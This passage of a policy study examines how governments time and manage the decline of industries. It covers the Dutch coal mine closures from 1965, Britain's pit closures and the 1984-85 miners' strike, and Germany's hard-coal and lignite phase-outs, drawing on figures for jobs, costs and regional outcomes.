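A strong government can end a deadlock, but it may do so by passing the cost to people who are not in the room. The political scientist Alan Jacobs addressed this in a 2011 book on pension policy in Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States. As Boston (2014), in *Governing for the Future*, summarises it, governments are most likely to accept costs now for the sake of later benefits under three conditions:

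1. **Electoral safety.** Ministers can take an unpopular decision without much fear of losing office over it.
2. **Expected long-term benefit.** Political leaders broadly agree that the policy will pay off, and that later politicians are unlikely to spoil it.
3. **Institutional capacity.** The political system gives the organised groups that would bear the cost sufficient reason to accept it, because their alternatives are worse.

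*The Politics of When* (Jacobs 2008) argues that organised groups do look ahead, but would rather shift a future cost onto somebody else than pay to reduce it. They accept a sacrifice when the political system prevents them from shifting the cost.

The main evidence is a comparison of Britain and the United States, which had similar earnings-related pensions in the late 1970s and faced similar increases in cost. American politicians imposed substantial costs quickly, in 1977 and again in 1983. The tax rises and benefit cuts in the 1983 law amounted to more than half a per cent of GDP a year for the rest of the decade. Britain's 1986 law mainly cut future pensions, and its cuts to the earnings-related scheme took full effect only in 2010. Yet Britain had a centralised government with a large majority, while in America the president and both houses of Congress could all obstruct a reform, so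 a government's strength does not by itself explain how soon it acts. Jacobs argues that obstacles to shifting the cost can make investment more likely, even though they also make it harder to pass a law.

This conclusion rests on only two countries. Electoral safety is also hard to measure in advance, and researchers may wrongly infer that a government was safe because it acted. Forecasts of a reform's benefits can be wrong too, so voters had some reason to be sceptical. Projections in 1983 showed the American system staying solvent until 2060, but by 2007 its trustees expected the fund to run out in 2041, as Jacobs and Matthews note.

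Jacobs's measure also differs from notice because it dates a reform by when people start to pay, whereas notice runs from the binding decision. A British worker who was 41 in 1986 had 24 years to prepare for the full cut. By Jacobs's standard the government postponed the cost, even though it had already made the decision. A worker with time to save more might well prefer that to an immediate tax rise.

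### When waiting is worth its price

Acting early on a wrong forecast can be expensive. British ministers moved quickly in 1974 on a forecast that coal would recover, and the investment that followed left more capacity to close in the 1980s. Preparing for a decline that never comes can also waste money or shut firms that could have survived. Forecasts tend to improve as the date approaches, so waiting can lead to a better decision. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known *option value*.

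Boston suggests that failing to act is unjustified when a future harm is clearly foreseeable, serious and cheap to avoid. Few forecasts of industrial decline are that clear, so a government has to compare the risks. Let

- *p* be the chance that the forecast is right,
- *W* the money wasted if the government prepares and the forecast is wrong,
- *D* the extra loss from preparing late if the forecast is right, and
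- *q* the chance that waiting will settle whether it is right.

Provided that late preparation is still better than none, waiting is worth its price when

*q* × (1 − *p*) × *W* > *p* × *D*.

The left side is the waste the government can expect to avoid by waiting, and the right side is the harm it can expect to cause.

Suppose a forecast has a 70 per cent chance of being right, preparing for nothing would waste 100 million euros, and starting a year late would add 20 million to the losses. If waiting a year is certain to show whether the forecast is right, it avoids an expected 30 million of waste and causes an expected 14 million of harm, so the government should wait. If there is only a one-in-four chance of finding out, the benefit falls to 7.5 million while the expected harm stays the same, so the government should act now. Because waiting is justified only if it is likely enough to settle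 the question, a government with good reasons to wait should be able to say what it expects to learn and when, and it should be paying for the research.

Whether it makes sense to wait can differ between measures for the same shock. If the forecast is wrong and the mine survives, a survey of miners' ages and skills will have wasted little money, but closing the mine would have wasted a great deal. It can therefore make sense to start the survey at once and wait on the closure. The Dutch did something similar when they abandoned their new coalfield before deciding to shrink the old one.

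The harm done by waiting also depends on how much time is left. A government with sixteen years' warning can usually take a year to improve the forecast. Shipbuilding countries had about three years from 1976, so a year's delay would have used up a third of their lead time. The harm rises sharply once the remaining time is shorter than the preparation takes. If a two-year retraining course starts eighteen months before a shipyard closes, for example, the welders will lose their jobs six months before they qualify for other work.

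## How the Netherlands announced and carried out the closure of its coal mines

In 1958 the Dutch mines and their coke plants employed 55,000 people, more than in any other year since the war. Industrial customers were already buying less coal, and over the next seven years 10,000 jobs disappeared without a closure programme. Jochems (1971), who headed personnel planning at the State Mines, the largest mining company, gives two reasons: rising productivity meant that the mines needed fewer men, and they struggled to find Dutchmen willing to work underground, so they hired foreigners instead. This labour shortage made the industry look less likely to close.

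In 1959 drillers found a huge gas field near Slochteren, in the northern province of Groningen. The State Mines were then sinking two shafts for a new mine, the Beatrix. The shafts reached 510 metres by 1962, but the mine never opened. In 1964 the economics minister, Andriessen, still declared his confidence in Limburg coal. Hubben, who chaired the union of mine staff, recalls in *De rol van de vakbeweging bij de afbouw van de mijnindustrie* (1971) that anyone who openly raised the closure of a pit that year risked being denounced as a troublemaker who was making recruitment even harder. His union had been pressing the government to say what future it saw for coal. The State Mines had begun technical preparations early in 1964 for merging two pits, the Emma and the Hendrik.

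A new minister, Joop den Uyl, ended the uncertainty with the First Mining Memorandum of 14 December 1965. In Molkenboer's account, the case for closure began with weak demand for Dutch coal. Dutch steelmakers had no ownership ties to the mines and bought coal wherever it was cheapest. Power stations were turning to oil and gas, and households were giving up coal stoves. Wages made up two-thirds of the cost of Dutch coal, while American producers mined some of theirs in open pits and shipped it ever more cheaply. Exporting the surplus would have required large subsidies, which would in effect have gone to foreign customers. The best argument for keeping the mines was security in case oil imports stopped, but Groningen gas could provide that security for much less money.

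Neighbouring countries faced similar competition but covered more of their mines' losses. According to Paumen, Germany, France and Belgium interpreted the subsidy rules of the European Coal and Steel Community, the common market for coal and steel that they shared with the Netherlands, more loosely. The Dutch ministry thought delaying closure would only make it more expensive. Wages were rising, so redundancy support would cost more each year, and foreign coalfields would soon be competing for the same new factories. Subsidised mines would also have employed more and more foreign workers to dig coal for which there was no demand.

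The memorandum's timetable was more cautious than this reasoning. It scheduled the Maurits, a state mine with 8,000 jobs, to close between 1966 and 1969. One of two small private mines was to close before 1970, and the state-owned Wilhelmina between 1970 and 1972.

### No closure without replacement work

The government published the memorandum only when it could announce a large new employer at the same time. DAF, a Dutch vehicle maker, would build a car plant at Born, in the same district as the Maurits mine. The plant would provide 6,000 jobs to replace some of the 8,000 lost at the mine, and the ministry expected existing vacancies and other new firms to provide the rest. It offered subsidies to companies that built on designated industrial estates. The state and the State Mines took part in the DAF project.

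The procedure for obtaining European aid reinforced the principle of "no closure without sufficient replacement work". A company that wanted help for its displaced workers first had to describe the planned closure to the Dutch government. The government could apply to the Coal and Steel Community only once it was satisfied that enough other work would be available and that the unions agreed to the plan. The Community paid half the cost of the main benefits from a levy on coal and steel firms. The Dutch state paid the other half, and the whole cost of some extensions.

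This gave the unions something close to a veto. The two Catholic unions had organised 65 per cent of the miners and 85 per cent of the staff, and by Hubben's account no economics minister was prepared to approve a closure programme without union consent. The unions themselves had demanded the replacement-work condition, arguing that the government owed the region new jobs because it was closing the mines to benefit the national economy.

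In practice, the condition tied closures to jobs that a firm had announced but might not create for years. The Maurits stopped producing coal in 1967, when DAF was due to have only 500 workers at Born. All 8,000 people at the mine had left within three years. According to the quarterly figures in Hellemans, DAF kept close to its schedule until the end of 1968, when it had 1,400 workers against a planned 1,500. A year later it had 1,955 instead of 3,500, and by September 1970 it had 2,305.

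Other employers hired the miners from the Maurits before the car plant could. In 1967 the government was already worried that too few miners would be left to staff the new factories, and DAF later recruited abroad. The DAF announcement therefore mattered less for matching individual miners to jobs than it appeared to in 1965. It may have mattered more for winning consent, since it gave the unions a named employer and a number to point to when they accepted the closure.

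### Where the miners went

According to Jochems, the memorandum forecast a little over 10,000 job losses in three years, and Hellemans gives a similar rate. The mines actually lost 30,000 jobs in five years. Customers switched from coal to gas and miners found other work faster than planned, so in 1967 the government brought closures forward and added new ones. The Wilhelmina mine stopped producing in 1969, at least a year before its closure was due to begin.

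Between mid-1965 and mid-1970, 33,500 people left the mines, while 3,500 joined. Jochems gives their destinations:

| Destination | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Job with an outside employer | 13,400 | 40% |
| Old-age or disability pension | 5,800 | 17% |
| Early-retirement bridge | 4,800 | 14% |
| Return to home country (foreign workers) | 3,900 | 12% |
| Job in the State Mines' chemical works | 3,500 | 10% |
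| Sheltered workshop | 2,100 | 6% |
| Total | 33,500 | 100% |

About half of those who left went to another ordinary job, and nearly a third retired. According to the company, the foreign workers resigned voluntarily. Sheltered workshops gave jobs such as cleaning, packing and making toy cars to people whom ordinary firms would not hire, usually for medical reasons. Jochems stated that almost nobody had become unemployed through dismissal. A miner could turn down several job offers before a joint committee of employers and employees considered his case, and the committee seldom had to meet.

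The mining companies' placement office found vacancies first and then searched the pits for suitable men, reversing the usual practice of registering a jobseeker and then looking for a post. It could offer an employer a group of younger and older workers together, which helped it place men whom nobody would have hired individually. Nearly 5,000 people retrained, many on courses designed with their future employer.

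Men in their forties were the hardest to find new jobs for. Underground workers with enough service drew a pension at 55, and a bridging benefit could cover the five years before that. In 1966 the State Mines provisionally set the last closure for the end of 1974. A man born in 1924 would be 50 by then and could go straight on to the benefit. A man born in 1925 would be a year too young, and in 1966 he was already 41, an age at which outside employers were losing interest. The company called these men the "threatened" age group and tried to find jobs for them first. By mid-1970 it had hardly any underground workers left who had been born between 1925 and 1930.

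Older miners waiting to qualify for the bridge moved from closing pits to those still open, but few of them could work at the coal face. Hellemans explains that a pit needed about 55 face workers for every 45 others. The mines therefore had to keep some of the young men whom the new factories most wanted. A young miner who resigned before the company could spare him lost his claim to adjustment aid. From late 1969, the mines were also recruiting foreigners again. Closing the pits faster would have freed young miners for the factories but left older miners without work before they qualified for the bridge.

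### The wage top-up

Underground work paid better than most jobs on the surface, so a miner who found new work often took a pay cut. The adjustment scheme covered 60 per cent of the difference:

top-up = 0.6 × (old wage − new wage).

A miner who went from a mining job paying 100 to a new job paying 75 received a supplement of 15, which brought his income to 90. The supplement lasted from one to two and a half years, depending on his age and length of service, and was meant to let families adjust gradually. It was an early form of wage insurance, which the United States and Canada tried decades later.

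Miners received the top-up only if they took a job, which gave them a reason to accept lower-paid work instead of holding out for their old wage. But the top-up shrank as the new wage rose, and a miner who matched his old wage got nothing. If his new job paid 85 instead of 75, the top-up fell from 15 to 9 and his total income rose from 90 to 94, so he kept only 4 of the extra 10 while the payments lasted.

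Only 17,000 of the 33,500 leavers received adjustment aid: 9,500 who went to outside employers, 2,700 who moved within the mining companies and 4,800 on the bridge. Of the rest, about 6,000 went straight to a pension, 2,500 resigned and 1,000 moved to jobs that paid no less. The other 7,000 had left before the authorities listed their pit as a closure project. A miner who left in 1965 because he expected his pit to close could therefore get no aid, even though a colleague who stayed until it was listed got the top-up.

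### How many jobs the closure cost

Accounts of the closure give totals from 45,000 to 100,000, mostly because they count different things. The highest figure comes from a former regional union president whose recollections appear in ECDPM's *Limburg’s black gold, the move away from it*.

| Total | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 45,000 | Jobs in mines and coke plants in mid-1965 | Jochems |
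| 50,000 | People expected to leave from 1965 to 1975, including 5,000 hired in those years | Hellemans |
| 54,000 | Mining jobs in 1965 plus the State Mines' chemical workers, whom official figures also assigned to mining | Jochems |
| About 75,000 | Most likely miners and suppliers' workers | Caldecott and colleagues |
| About 80,000 | 45,000 mining jobs and 35,000 in firms serving the mines | Paumen |
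| Some 100,000 | Workers involved in the transition over 20 years | ECDPM |

The right figure for judging what happened to the miners is 45,000. The effect on Limburg was larger, but nobody has a reliable count of the suppliers' losses. Jochems considered the numbers hard to establish and noted that many suppliers had switched to other business, while some had cut staff or closed. The promise of work or a pension did not cover suppliers' employees. The miners' favorable employment record therefore omits people who lost their jobs for the same reason and had much less protection.

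### The slump and the move of state offices

The Dutch economy slowed from late 1966, early in the closures, and German firms across the border needed fewer commuters. Between mid-1967 and autumn 1968, male jobseekers outnumbered vacancies by a larger share of the workforce in South Limburg than in the north of the country, where unemployment had traditionally been high. The mines still shed 8,000 jobs in 1967 and another 6,000 in 1968.

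As in the British coalfields, some of the help for former miners put other jobseekers at a disadvantage. Nijsten points out in *Evaluatie van het regionaal-economisch beleid in het herstructureringsgebied Zuid-Limburg na de mijnsluiting* that subsidies made former miners cheap to hire, so employers took them ahead of others. The regional development agency later acknowledged that the mines had met their targets partly by disadvantaging other groups.

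New factories were also slow to fill up. By the end of 1969 subsidised firms had planned 14,894 jobs in the area and created 6,191, of which former miners held about half. Some of the remaining jobs were simply delayed, since a factory takes years to build and staff. But after 1970 firms planned fewer jobs, and most applications came from companies already in the region. Frans Dohmen, who had led the Catholic miners' union, blamed the loss of one large investor on the subsidies that kept private pits open. He recalled that the American firm Burroughs had considered Limburg, but three pits would have had to close to supply its workers. Burroughs went to Belgium, where its two plants employed 8,000 people.

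The government had most control over jobs in its own offices. By 1969 it had brought only one large institution to the area, the civil servants' pension fund, ABP, in Heerlen. In 1972 a third memorandum set a target of 2,000 government jobs within four or five years and another 3,000 later. The national statistics office, CBS, opened a large branch in Heerlen, and tax and defence offices came to Heerlen and Kerkrade. The government met the first target at the end of 1977, twelve years after it had announced the closures. Some of the jobs went to people who moved to the area with the offices. In *De arbeidsmarkt in Limburg 1960–2005*, Derks attributes a peak in migration to the province in the early 1970s to the arrival of these offices.

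By then the oil crisis had pushed the whole country into a long slump. From 1974 the job situation in South Limburg was worse than just after the first closures. Male unemployment there was 7.6 per cent in 1977, and youth unemployment peaked at 22 per cent in 1976 and 1977, according to the union president's account. The early-retirement bridge had taken older men out of the labour force, but their jobs had disappeared instead of passing to young people.

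Nijsten concludes that chemicals had replaced coal as the region's dominant employer, and that most of the subsidised firms had few links with each other and could easily move away. Many of these firms were in industries that were losing jobs nationally. In 1965 the government had promised work for every miner, but in a 1978 policy paper it aimed only to stop unemployment in the area from rising before 1981.

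### What the labour market looked like decades later

Derks compares Limburg with the rest of the Netherlands up to 2005. The gap between the province's unemployment rate and the national rate grew until 1978. It then narrowed, at first because the government created many jobs, often temporary ones, and later because private employers recovered. By 1990 the gap had closed for Limburg as a whole and almost closed for the old mining area. The government then ended its special regional policy after 25 years, expecting the remaining difference to disappear within a few years.

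In 2004 unemployment in South Limburg was again a quarter above the national rate. The number of full-time equivalent jobs there did not return to its 1965 level until 1996. That 31-year gap overstates the effect of the mine closures, because national employment also fell back to its mid-1960s level in the slump of the early 1980s. But employment in South Limburg fell below its own mid-1960s level and took much longer to recover.

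Averaged over 1999 to 2003, the labour force participation rate of men aged 55 to 64 in South Limburg was still a fifth below the national average. The bridge to retirement doesn't explain this gap, because these men were only about 17 to 30 years old in 1965. A miner who took the bridge at 50 in 1970 would have been about 80 by then. If the closure was responsible, it worked through a longer-lasting effect, such as a shortage of jobs or a habit of leaving work early.

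Disability benefits are one possible channel for the closures' lasting effects. Until the early 1980s, Dutch officials considered a person's chances of finding work when deciding on a claim, so high unemployment led to more awards. In the early 2000s the share of men on disability benefits was still about a third higher in South Limburg than nationally, and the gap was not limited to older men. In Limburg as a whole, the share of the labour force employed in sheltered workshops was almost twice the national share. Health damage from mining explains some of the early difference in disability rates, but not the high rates among people who had never worked in a pit. Derks leaves open whether the setback of the 1990s was a late effect of the closures or of ending the regional policy.

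### How much was due to planning

The tight labour market helped a great deal in moving miners into new jobs. According to Nijsten, about a third of the miners who went to outside employers up to the end of 1969 joined firms that had received the regional subsidies. Another third went to other employers, a sixth left Limburg, and the destination of the rest is unknown. Jochems thought the planners had badly underestimated the number of existing vacancies and the growth of services. A government that copied the Dutch programme in a depressed region could not expect the same results.

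The chemical works also helped, though less than their later importance suggests. They took 3,500 miners in five years but grew by only about 2,000 jobs, so at least 1,500 of the miners must have filled jobs that other people had left. The State Mines reserved those vacancies for miners, which helped as much as the growth did. State ownership also allowed the government to start with its own pits, and the company could move older men between them. The private mines adopted the same age-group planning only in 1969. But public ownership did not guarantee an orderly closure, as the later closure of Britain's nationalised mines showed.

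Gas made the decision easier to afford. Between 1965 and 1970 Dutch gas consumption rose more than eightfold, and gas exports soon earned far more than coal exports had. Molkenboer put the total cost of the closure to the state at about 1,750 million guilders, then about 500 million dollars, or about 39,000 guilders for each of the 45,000 jobs, but he does not say that gas revenue paid for it. It is more certain that gas let the country close its mines without weakening its balance of payments or depending entirely on imported fuel.

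Planning mainly affected who bore the losses and when. With a boom alone, young miners would have found work but many men of 45 would not, because new employers kept asking for younger workers. The guarantee, the bridge and the age-group planning prevented that, and they still protected miners in the slump of 1967, when the market alone would not have. They could not protect suppliers' workers or the young people who came after.

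The early decision also let the government shrink the mining workforce while the economy was booming. If it had waited until 1970, with subsidies keeping the pits open and the workforce still shrinking by 1,500 a year, about 37,500 workers would have remained, compared with the actual 15,000 in mid-1970. Even at the faster pace of 6,000 a year reached later, some 16,500 would still have been in the mines at the end of 1973, as the oil crisis began. Ministers in 1965 could not have foreseen the crisis, but they knew that employers were short of workers and had counted on those vacancies in their plan.

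## How Britain and Germany set the pace of coal closures

Cheap oil and gas undercut British and German coal at about the same time as Dutch coal, but both countries had far more miners, and neither used the boom years to plan an end to mining. Britain lost nine-tenths of its remaining coal jobs between the early 1980s and 1997, while Germany subsidised its last hard-coal mines until 2018. Godinho calls the British case an "unmanaged shock" and the German one a "managed delay". "Unmanaged shock" describes Britain in the 1980s much better than in the 1960s, when the country lost more mining jobs with far less conflict.

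### British closures before and after 1980

Rising, Dumas and colleagues (2021), in *Regional Just Transitions in the UK*, give job totals for both decades, from which the other rows follow.

| | 1960s | 1980s |
|---|---|---|
| Mining jobs at the start | 607,000 | 237,000 |
| Mining jobs at the end | 290,000 | 49,000 |
| Average loss per year | about 32,000 | about 19,000 |
| Share of jobs lost | 52% | 79% |

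Kaizuka (2024), in *Politics of a Just Transition*, counts 263 pit closures under Harold Wilson, the Labour prime minister from 1964 to 1970 and from 1974 to 1976, and 154 under Margaret Thatcher, who governed from 1979 to 1990.

A miner who lost his job in 1965 had better prospects than one who lost it in 1985. Unemployment was very low in the 1960s, so other employers were hiring. The National Coal Board could also offer many men work at another pit, and it moved some from Scotland and Durham to Yorkshire and the Midlands. At the end of the 1960s, about nine mining jobs remained for every ten lost during the decade, compared with fewer than three at the end of the 1980s. The board still offered transfers and early retirement in the 1980s, but a man who moved to another pit in 1985 could easily lose his job again a few years later.

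By the mid-1980s national unemployment was above 11 per cent. Thatcher's government had also sharply reduced the regional aid that earlier governments had used to attract employers to declining areas. It was closing fewer mines a year than Wilson's had, but there were far fewer jobs for the miners to go to.

### The strike of 1984–85

The Coal Board and the mining unions had a procedure for discussing closures but no agreement on the grounds for closing a pit. Local managers presented a pit's results to the unions, which could appeal to the national board before it decided. The National Union of Mineworkers accepted closure when a pit was exhausted or unsafe. Arthur Scargill, its president from 1981, insisted that all other pits stay open, including those the board called uneconomic. The board had lost £428 million in 1981–82 and wanted to close those pits.

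The union could cite the 1974 Plan for Coal for its promise of a long-term future, and the government could cite it for its assumption that old capacity would close every year.

On 1 March 1984 local managers announced that Cortonwood, a Yorkshire pit, would close within weeks, although it had not gone through the review procedure. The board then announced national capacity cuts that meant closing about 20 pits. To the union, this showed that the procedure offered no protection. Thatcher maintained that the dispute was for the board and the union to settle. According to Kaizuka, however, her government had discussed closing a further 75 pits over three years. Miners who suspected a larger programme were right, but they had no published plan to negotiate over or prepare for.

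In October 1984 the board averted a second strike, by the deputies who supervised safety underground. It promised to put Cortonwood and four other disputed pits through the existing closure procedure and to add an independent body to hear appeals. That body could only give advice, and Scargill's union rejected the deal. The procedure could not settle whether losing money was a reason to close a pit.

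The strike had most of the features of the war of attrition that Alesina and Drazen modelled. Each side had reason to expect the other to give in. Miners' strikes had succeeded in 1972 and 1974, and the threat of another in 1981 had made Thatcher's government abandon plans to close 23 pits. This time the government had built up large stocks of coal. The union began its strike in spring, when demand for coal was falling, and held no national ballot. Many miners in Nottinghamshire kept working. The strikers returned to work in March 1985 without a settlement.

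The year-long dispute over whether pits should close left little room to discuss the future of the towns around them. It overshadowed proposals by the Trades Union Congress, the national federation of unions, to create jobs in mining areas. The government improved redundancy pay, so that miners aged 21 to 50 with at least ten years' service could get £1,000 for each year they had worked. Some spent most of the money on debts from the strike. The redundancy scheme cost the government more than £2 billion.

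### When help reached the British coalfields

The Coal Board set up a company in 1984 to lend to small businesses and help miners look for work. Help for the towns took much longer to arrive. The table dates each measure relative to 1984, when the main run of closures began. The amounts are not adjusted for inflation, and most come from Rising and colleagues.

| Measure | Period | Public money | Years after 1984 |
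|---|---|---|---|
| British Coal Enterprise | from 1984 | Annual budget of £10 million, later £40 million | 0 |
| RECHAR, a European fund for coal areas | 1990–1999 | 46% of the second round's cost in north-east England | 6 |
| Single Regeneration Budget, for poor areas of England | 1994–2001 | £600–800 million for coalfields, out of £5.7 billion | 10 |
| National Coalfields Programme, to clean up and reuse mine sites | 1996–2017 | £387 million at first, £880 million in the end | 12 |
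| Coalfields Regeneration Trust, for community projects | from 1999 | About £300 million over 20 years | 15 |
| Coalfields Enterprise and Growth Funds, to invest in new firms | 2004–2014 | £25 million | 20 |

The new Labour government set up the Coalfields Task Force in 1997 at the urging of coalfield councils. In 1998 the task force recommended creating the trust and the enterprise fund and cleaning up mine sites, and the government committed £1.1 billion to the three programmes. The trust opened in 1999, when miners who had lost their jobs at 40 in 1985 were 54.

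Britain was an extreme case of regeneration starting later than coal closures. *Coal Industry Restructuring* (2002), a review by the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), concluded that this had usually happened in Western Europe.

The early help was also small. Rising and colleagues cite an estimate that British Coal Enterprise replaced about one in 14 of the jobs lost. Interviews in 2004 with some 40 former miners in South Yorkshire suggest why it did little for them. Sixty per cent had received no retraining or help with finding work, and miners had to spend six months on benefits before they could retrain. By 2009 the enterprise fund had created 482 jobs at a cost of £16,500 each, which was good value, but the mines had shed 170,000 jobs.

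Even the larger programmes may have done little for the people they were meant to help. The Single Regeneration Budget brought jobs to the areas it funded, but local residents' employment rate did not rise because commuters took the jobs. The managers of the National Coalfields Programme cleaned up all the abandoned sites but kept no record of who got the new jobs there.

### The coalfields four decades later

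*The State of the Coalfields 2024* (Fothergill, Gore and Leather, 2024) compares Britain's former coalfields, home to 5.7 million people, with the country as a whole.

| Measure | Former coalfields | National average |
|---|---|---|
| Employee jobs per 100 residents of working age, 2022 | 57 | 75 |
| Residents in bad or very bad health, 2021 (England and Wales) | 7.1% | 5.2% |
| Residents claiming disability benefits, 2023 | 10.4% | 7.7% |
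| Life expectancy of men, 2020–22 | 78 years | 79 years |
| Unemployment rate, 2023 | 3.7% | 3.8% |

The unemployment rate makes the coalfields' recovery look complete because it counts only people who are looking for work. One in six coalfield residents aged 16 to 64 claims an out-of-work benefit. This pattern goes back to the closures, when about a tenth of working-age men in the coalfields moved onto disability benefits, early retirement or other long-term schemes. Mining damaged many men's health, but few of today's residents ever worked in a pit, and the gap in life expectancy is as wide for women as for men.

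The shortage of jobs in the coalfields partly reflects their location. About 350,000 more people commute out of the coalfields than into them, and commuting from the Lothian coalfield to a good job in Edinburgh is not a sign of failure. But in South Wales, which has 46 jobs for every 100 residents of working age, Fothergill and colleagues think many people commute because there is so little work nearby.

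Location also affected which places recovered. Warehouses now employ 176,000 people in the former coalfields, almost as many as the mines did just before the strike. The Yorkshire coalfield, with its motorways and cleared colliery sites, has 59,000 of these jobs, while South Wales, which went through the same national closure policy, has only about 6,000.

These figures cannot show whether the closures of the 1960s did less lasting harm. The map they are based on covers only places where mining was still a major employer in 1981, so it leaves out areas such as west Durham, where most pits had closed by then.

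### How Germany closed its hard-coal mines without forced redundancies

In 1968, ten years into the decline, the owners of most mines in the Ruhr merged them into a single company, Ruhrkohle AG, under pressure from the federal government. The company, now called RAG, later took over the rest of Germany's hard-coal mines. *Social Engineering for Coal Mine Closures* (Van de Loo, 2019) describes how this consolidation made it possible to shrink the workforce without forced layoffs.

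Suppose a German pit closes and a 35-year-old miner there needs work. The company moves him to a surviving pit, where he replaces a 52-year-old who retires early. The state pays the older man *Anpassungsgeld* ("adjustment money") until his pension starts. The industry has one job fewer, but nobody is unemployed. If a different firm owned the second pit, it would have no reason to make room for the younger miner. The company also retrained younger men for jobs in other industries.

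This worked only while some pits stayed open, and German coal cost much more to mine than imported coal. Until 1995 electricity customers covered part of the difference through a levy on their bills, the *Kohlepfennig* ("coal penny"), and taxpayers covered much of the rest.

In 2007 Germany's federal government, the two coal-mining states, the miners' union and RAG agreed to end the subsidies in 2018. Parliament put the agreement into law, so the last miners had 11 years' notice. The long run-down suited the early retirement rules, because underground miners could draw the bridging payment from the age of 50 and a man who was 39 in 2007 would qualify in the final year. As in the Netherlands, miners' ages influenced the timetable.

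Germany's original law required parliament to review the decision by 2012, which gave supporters of coal a chance to reverse it. Parliament dropped that clause in 2011, after the European Union had set its own 2018 deadline for ending subsidies to uncompetitive mines. From then on, a German government that wanted to reverse the decision would also have had to persuade the rest of the EU.

Closing the mines did not end their costs. Mining has made parts of the Ruhr sink so far that they would flood if the pumps stopped, and mine water must stay well below the layers that supply drinking water. The 2007 agreement gave this permanent task to a new body, the RAG Foundation. The foundation received RAG's non-coal businesses, mainly the chemicals company now called Evonik, and pays for the pumping out of its dividends and investments. The capital needed to cover a permanent cost is

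capital = yearly cost ÷ yearly return after inflation.

For example, if pumping cost 200 million euros a year and the foundation earned 2 per cent after inflation, it would need 10 billion euros. If it earned only 1 per cent, it would need 20 billion. The arrangement is safer than a mining company's promise to pay, because the money does not depend on a mine staying in business. But taxpayers would probably have to cover any shortfall.

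Van de Loo, writing in a mining trade journal, concludes that German policy followed all the World Bank's lessons for closing mines fairly. This is generous, since by his own account the federal government never had an overall plan for the economies of the hard-coal regions. The states ran a changing series of programmes, and towns often had to manage on their own. He also counts parts of the Ruhr among Europe's left-behind industrial areas.

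Some German coal workers lost their jobs quickly. Employment in German hard coal and lignite (soft brown coal) fell from 339,000 in 1980 to 74,800 in 2000, according to UNECE. Much of that fall came in eastern Germany, where the lignite industry lost most of its jobs within a few years of reunification in 1990.

### The law to end coal power by 2038

Germany is now carrying out a second phase-out, centred on lignite, this time for climate reasons. A law of August 2020 requires the last coal-fired power station to close by 2038, which gives its workers up to 18 years' notice. The law also extends the early-retirement bridge to workers in lignite mines and coal power stations. The government approved 3,575 applications for this support between 2021 and the end of October 2026, according to Deutscher Bundestag's *Absicherung der Beschäftigten beim Kohleausstieg* (2026).

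A companion law provides up to 40 billion euros for the coal regions by 2038, including up to 14 billion for projects that the states choose. Germany decided on this regional aid before most of the losses, which it had failed to do for hard coal. Spending the money well is proving slow. North Rhine-Westphalia has about 5.18 billion euros for the Rhineland's lignite area. Berger (2026) reports in *Bund ändert Förderrichtlinien fürs Rheinische Revier* that the federal government has relaxed its rules to allow more time to find investors.

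The 2020 law also requires the government to review the phase-out regularly, including its effects on workers. The government missed the review deadlines of August 2022 and August 2026, as Böttger, Wissler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Soziale Absicherung der Beschäftigten beim Kohleausstieg*, a parliamentary question from the opposition party Die Linke. The economics ministry postponed the second review because planning for new gas power stations was taking time, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Wirtschaftsministerium* (2026). Those stations are supposed to supply electricity when wind and solar power fall short.

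The missed review matters most in the Rhineland, where the government and the energy company RWE agreed in 2022 to bring the end of coal power forward to 2030. Voogt (2026) reports in *Geplanter Ausstieg im Jahr 2030 wackelt* that the delay has put this date in doubt. Workers there who are planning to retire or retrain in 2030 now have less certainty than the law seems to give them.

Market forces could also close some mines ahead of schedule. A government commission noted in 2019 that about 80 per cent of a lignite mine's costs are fixed. If a mine costs 100 million euros a year at full output, halving the output saves only 10 million, and each tonne then costs 80 per cent more. A lignite mine usually supplies one or two power stations nearby, so when they run less often, the mine can become unprofitable long before 2038. Because 2038 is only the latest legal end date, many workers may get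 less notice than it suggests.

### What fast and slow closure cost

Godinho reports an estimate, attributed to the German parliament, that phasing out hard coal between 2006 and 2018 cost about 38 billion euros. Rising and colleagues give the same sum but describe it as money spent on diversifying the Ruhr's economy. Godinho's description is more plausible because the dates match the phase-out of mining. The figure is therefore poor evidence of what investing 38 billion euros in a region achieves.

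| | Britain after 1980 | Germany, 2006–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Mining jobs at the start | 237,000 | about 35,000 |
| Known public cost | Over £2 billion for redundancy, £1.1 billion for the three coalfield programmes, £600–800 million from the Single Regeneration Budget | About €38 billion |
| Who paid | Taxpayers, and miners and their towns through lower pay and fewer jobs | Mainly taxpayers |
| What the money bought | Lump sums for long-serving miners and, much later, cleared land and some new jobs | 11 years' notice, no forced redundancies and 12 more years of mining |

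The British items come to roughly £20,000 for each job lost in the 1980s, and the German estimate comes to more than a million euros for each job that existed in 2006. The real difference is smaller, because the British sum leaves out the mines' operating losses and decades of disability benefits, while the German one probably includes old liabilities that would have remained even if every pit had closed at once.

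Subsidising mines was an expensive way to support miners. If Germany had closed every pit at the end of 2006 and paid each of the 35,000 workers 40,000 euros a year until 2018, it would have spent about 17 billion euros, less than half the estimated cost of the subsidies. That would have protected miners' incomes but not those of suppliers, and the Ruhr would have lost its mining jobs all at once.

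The economic argument for Britain's rapid pit closures is that a loss-making mine ties up money and workers that could produce more elsewhere. The Coal Board lost nearly £2,000 per miner in 1981–82. Closing the worst pits stopped such losses and let power stations buy cheaper fuel. But miners could produce more elsewhere only if other employers hired them, as they usually did in the 1960s. In the 1980s many miners went on to long-term benefits instead, so the argument is much stronger for money and fuel than for labour.

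Critics of the German approach argue that subsidies delayed new industry in the Ruhr. Well-paid mining jobs kept skilled men from moving to new firms. Mining companies also owned much of the land suitable for factories, and some were reluctant to sell it to employers who would compete for their workers. A pit closure could make room for a new employer, as it did in Bochum, where Opel opened a car plant on the site of a former colliery in 1962. In Limburg, too, a union leader blamed subsidised pits for the loss of a large American investor.

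This criticism is strongest for the 1960s, when labour was scarce. After the mid-1970s new firms could hire from the Ruhr's many unemployed, and by 2006 the remaining 35,000 miners were a tiny part of a region of about five million people. By then the more serious objection was that the government had spent billions on keeping mines open but, as van de Loo observes, had no overall plan for what would replace them.

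## Subsidising or shrinking the shipyards in Sweden, Britain and Japan

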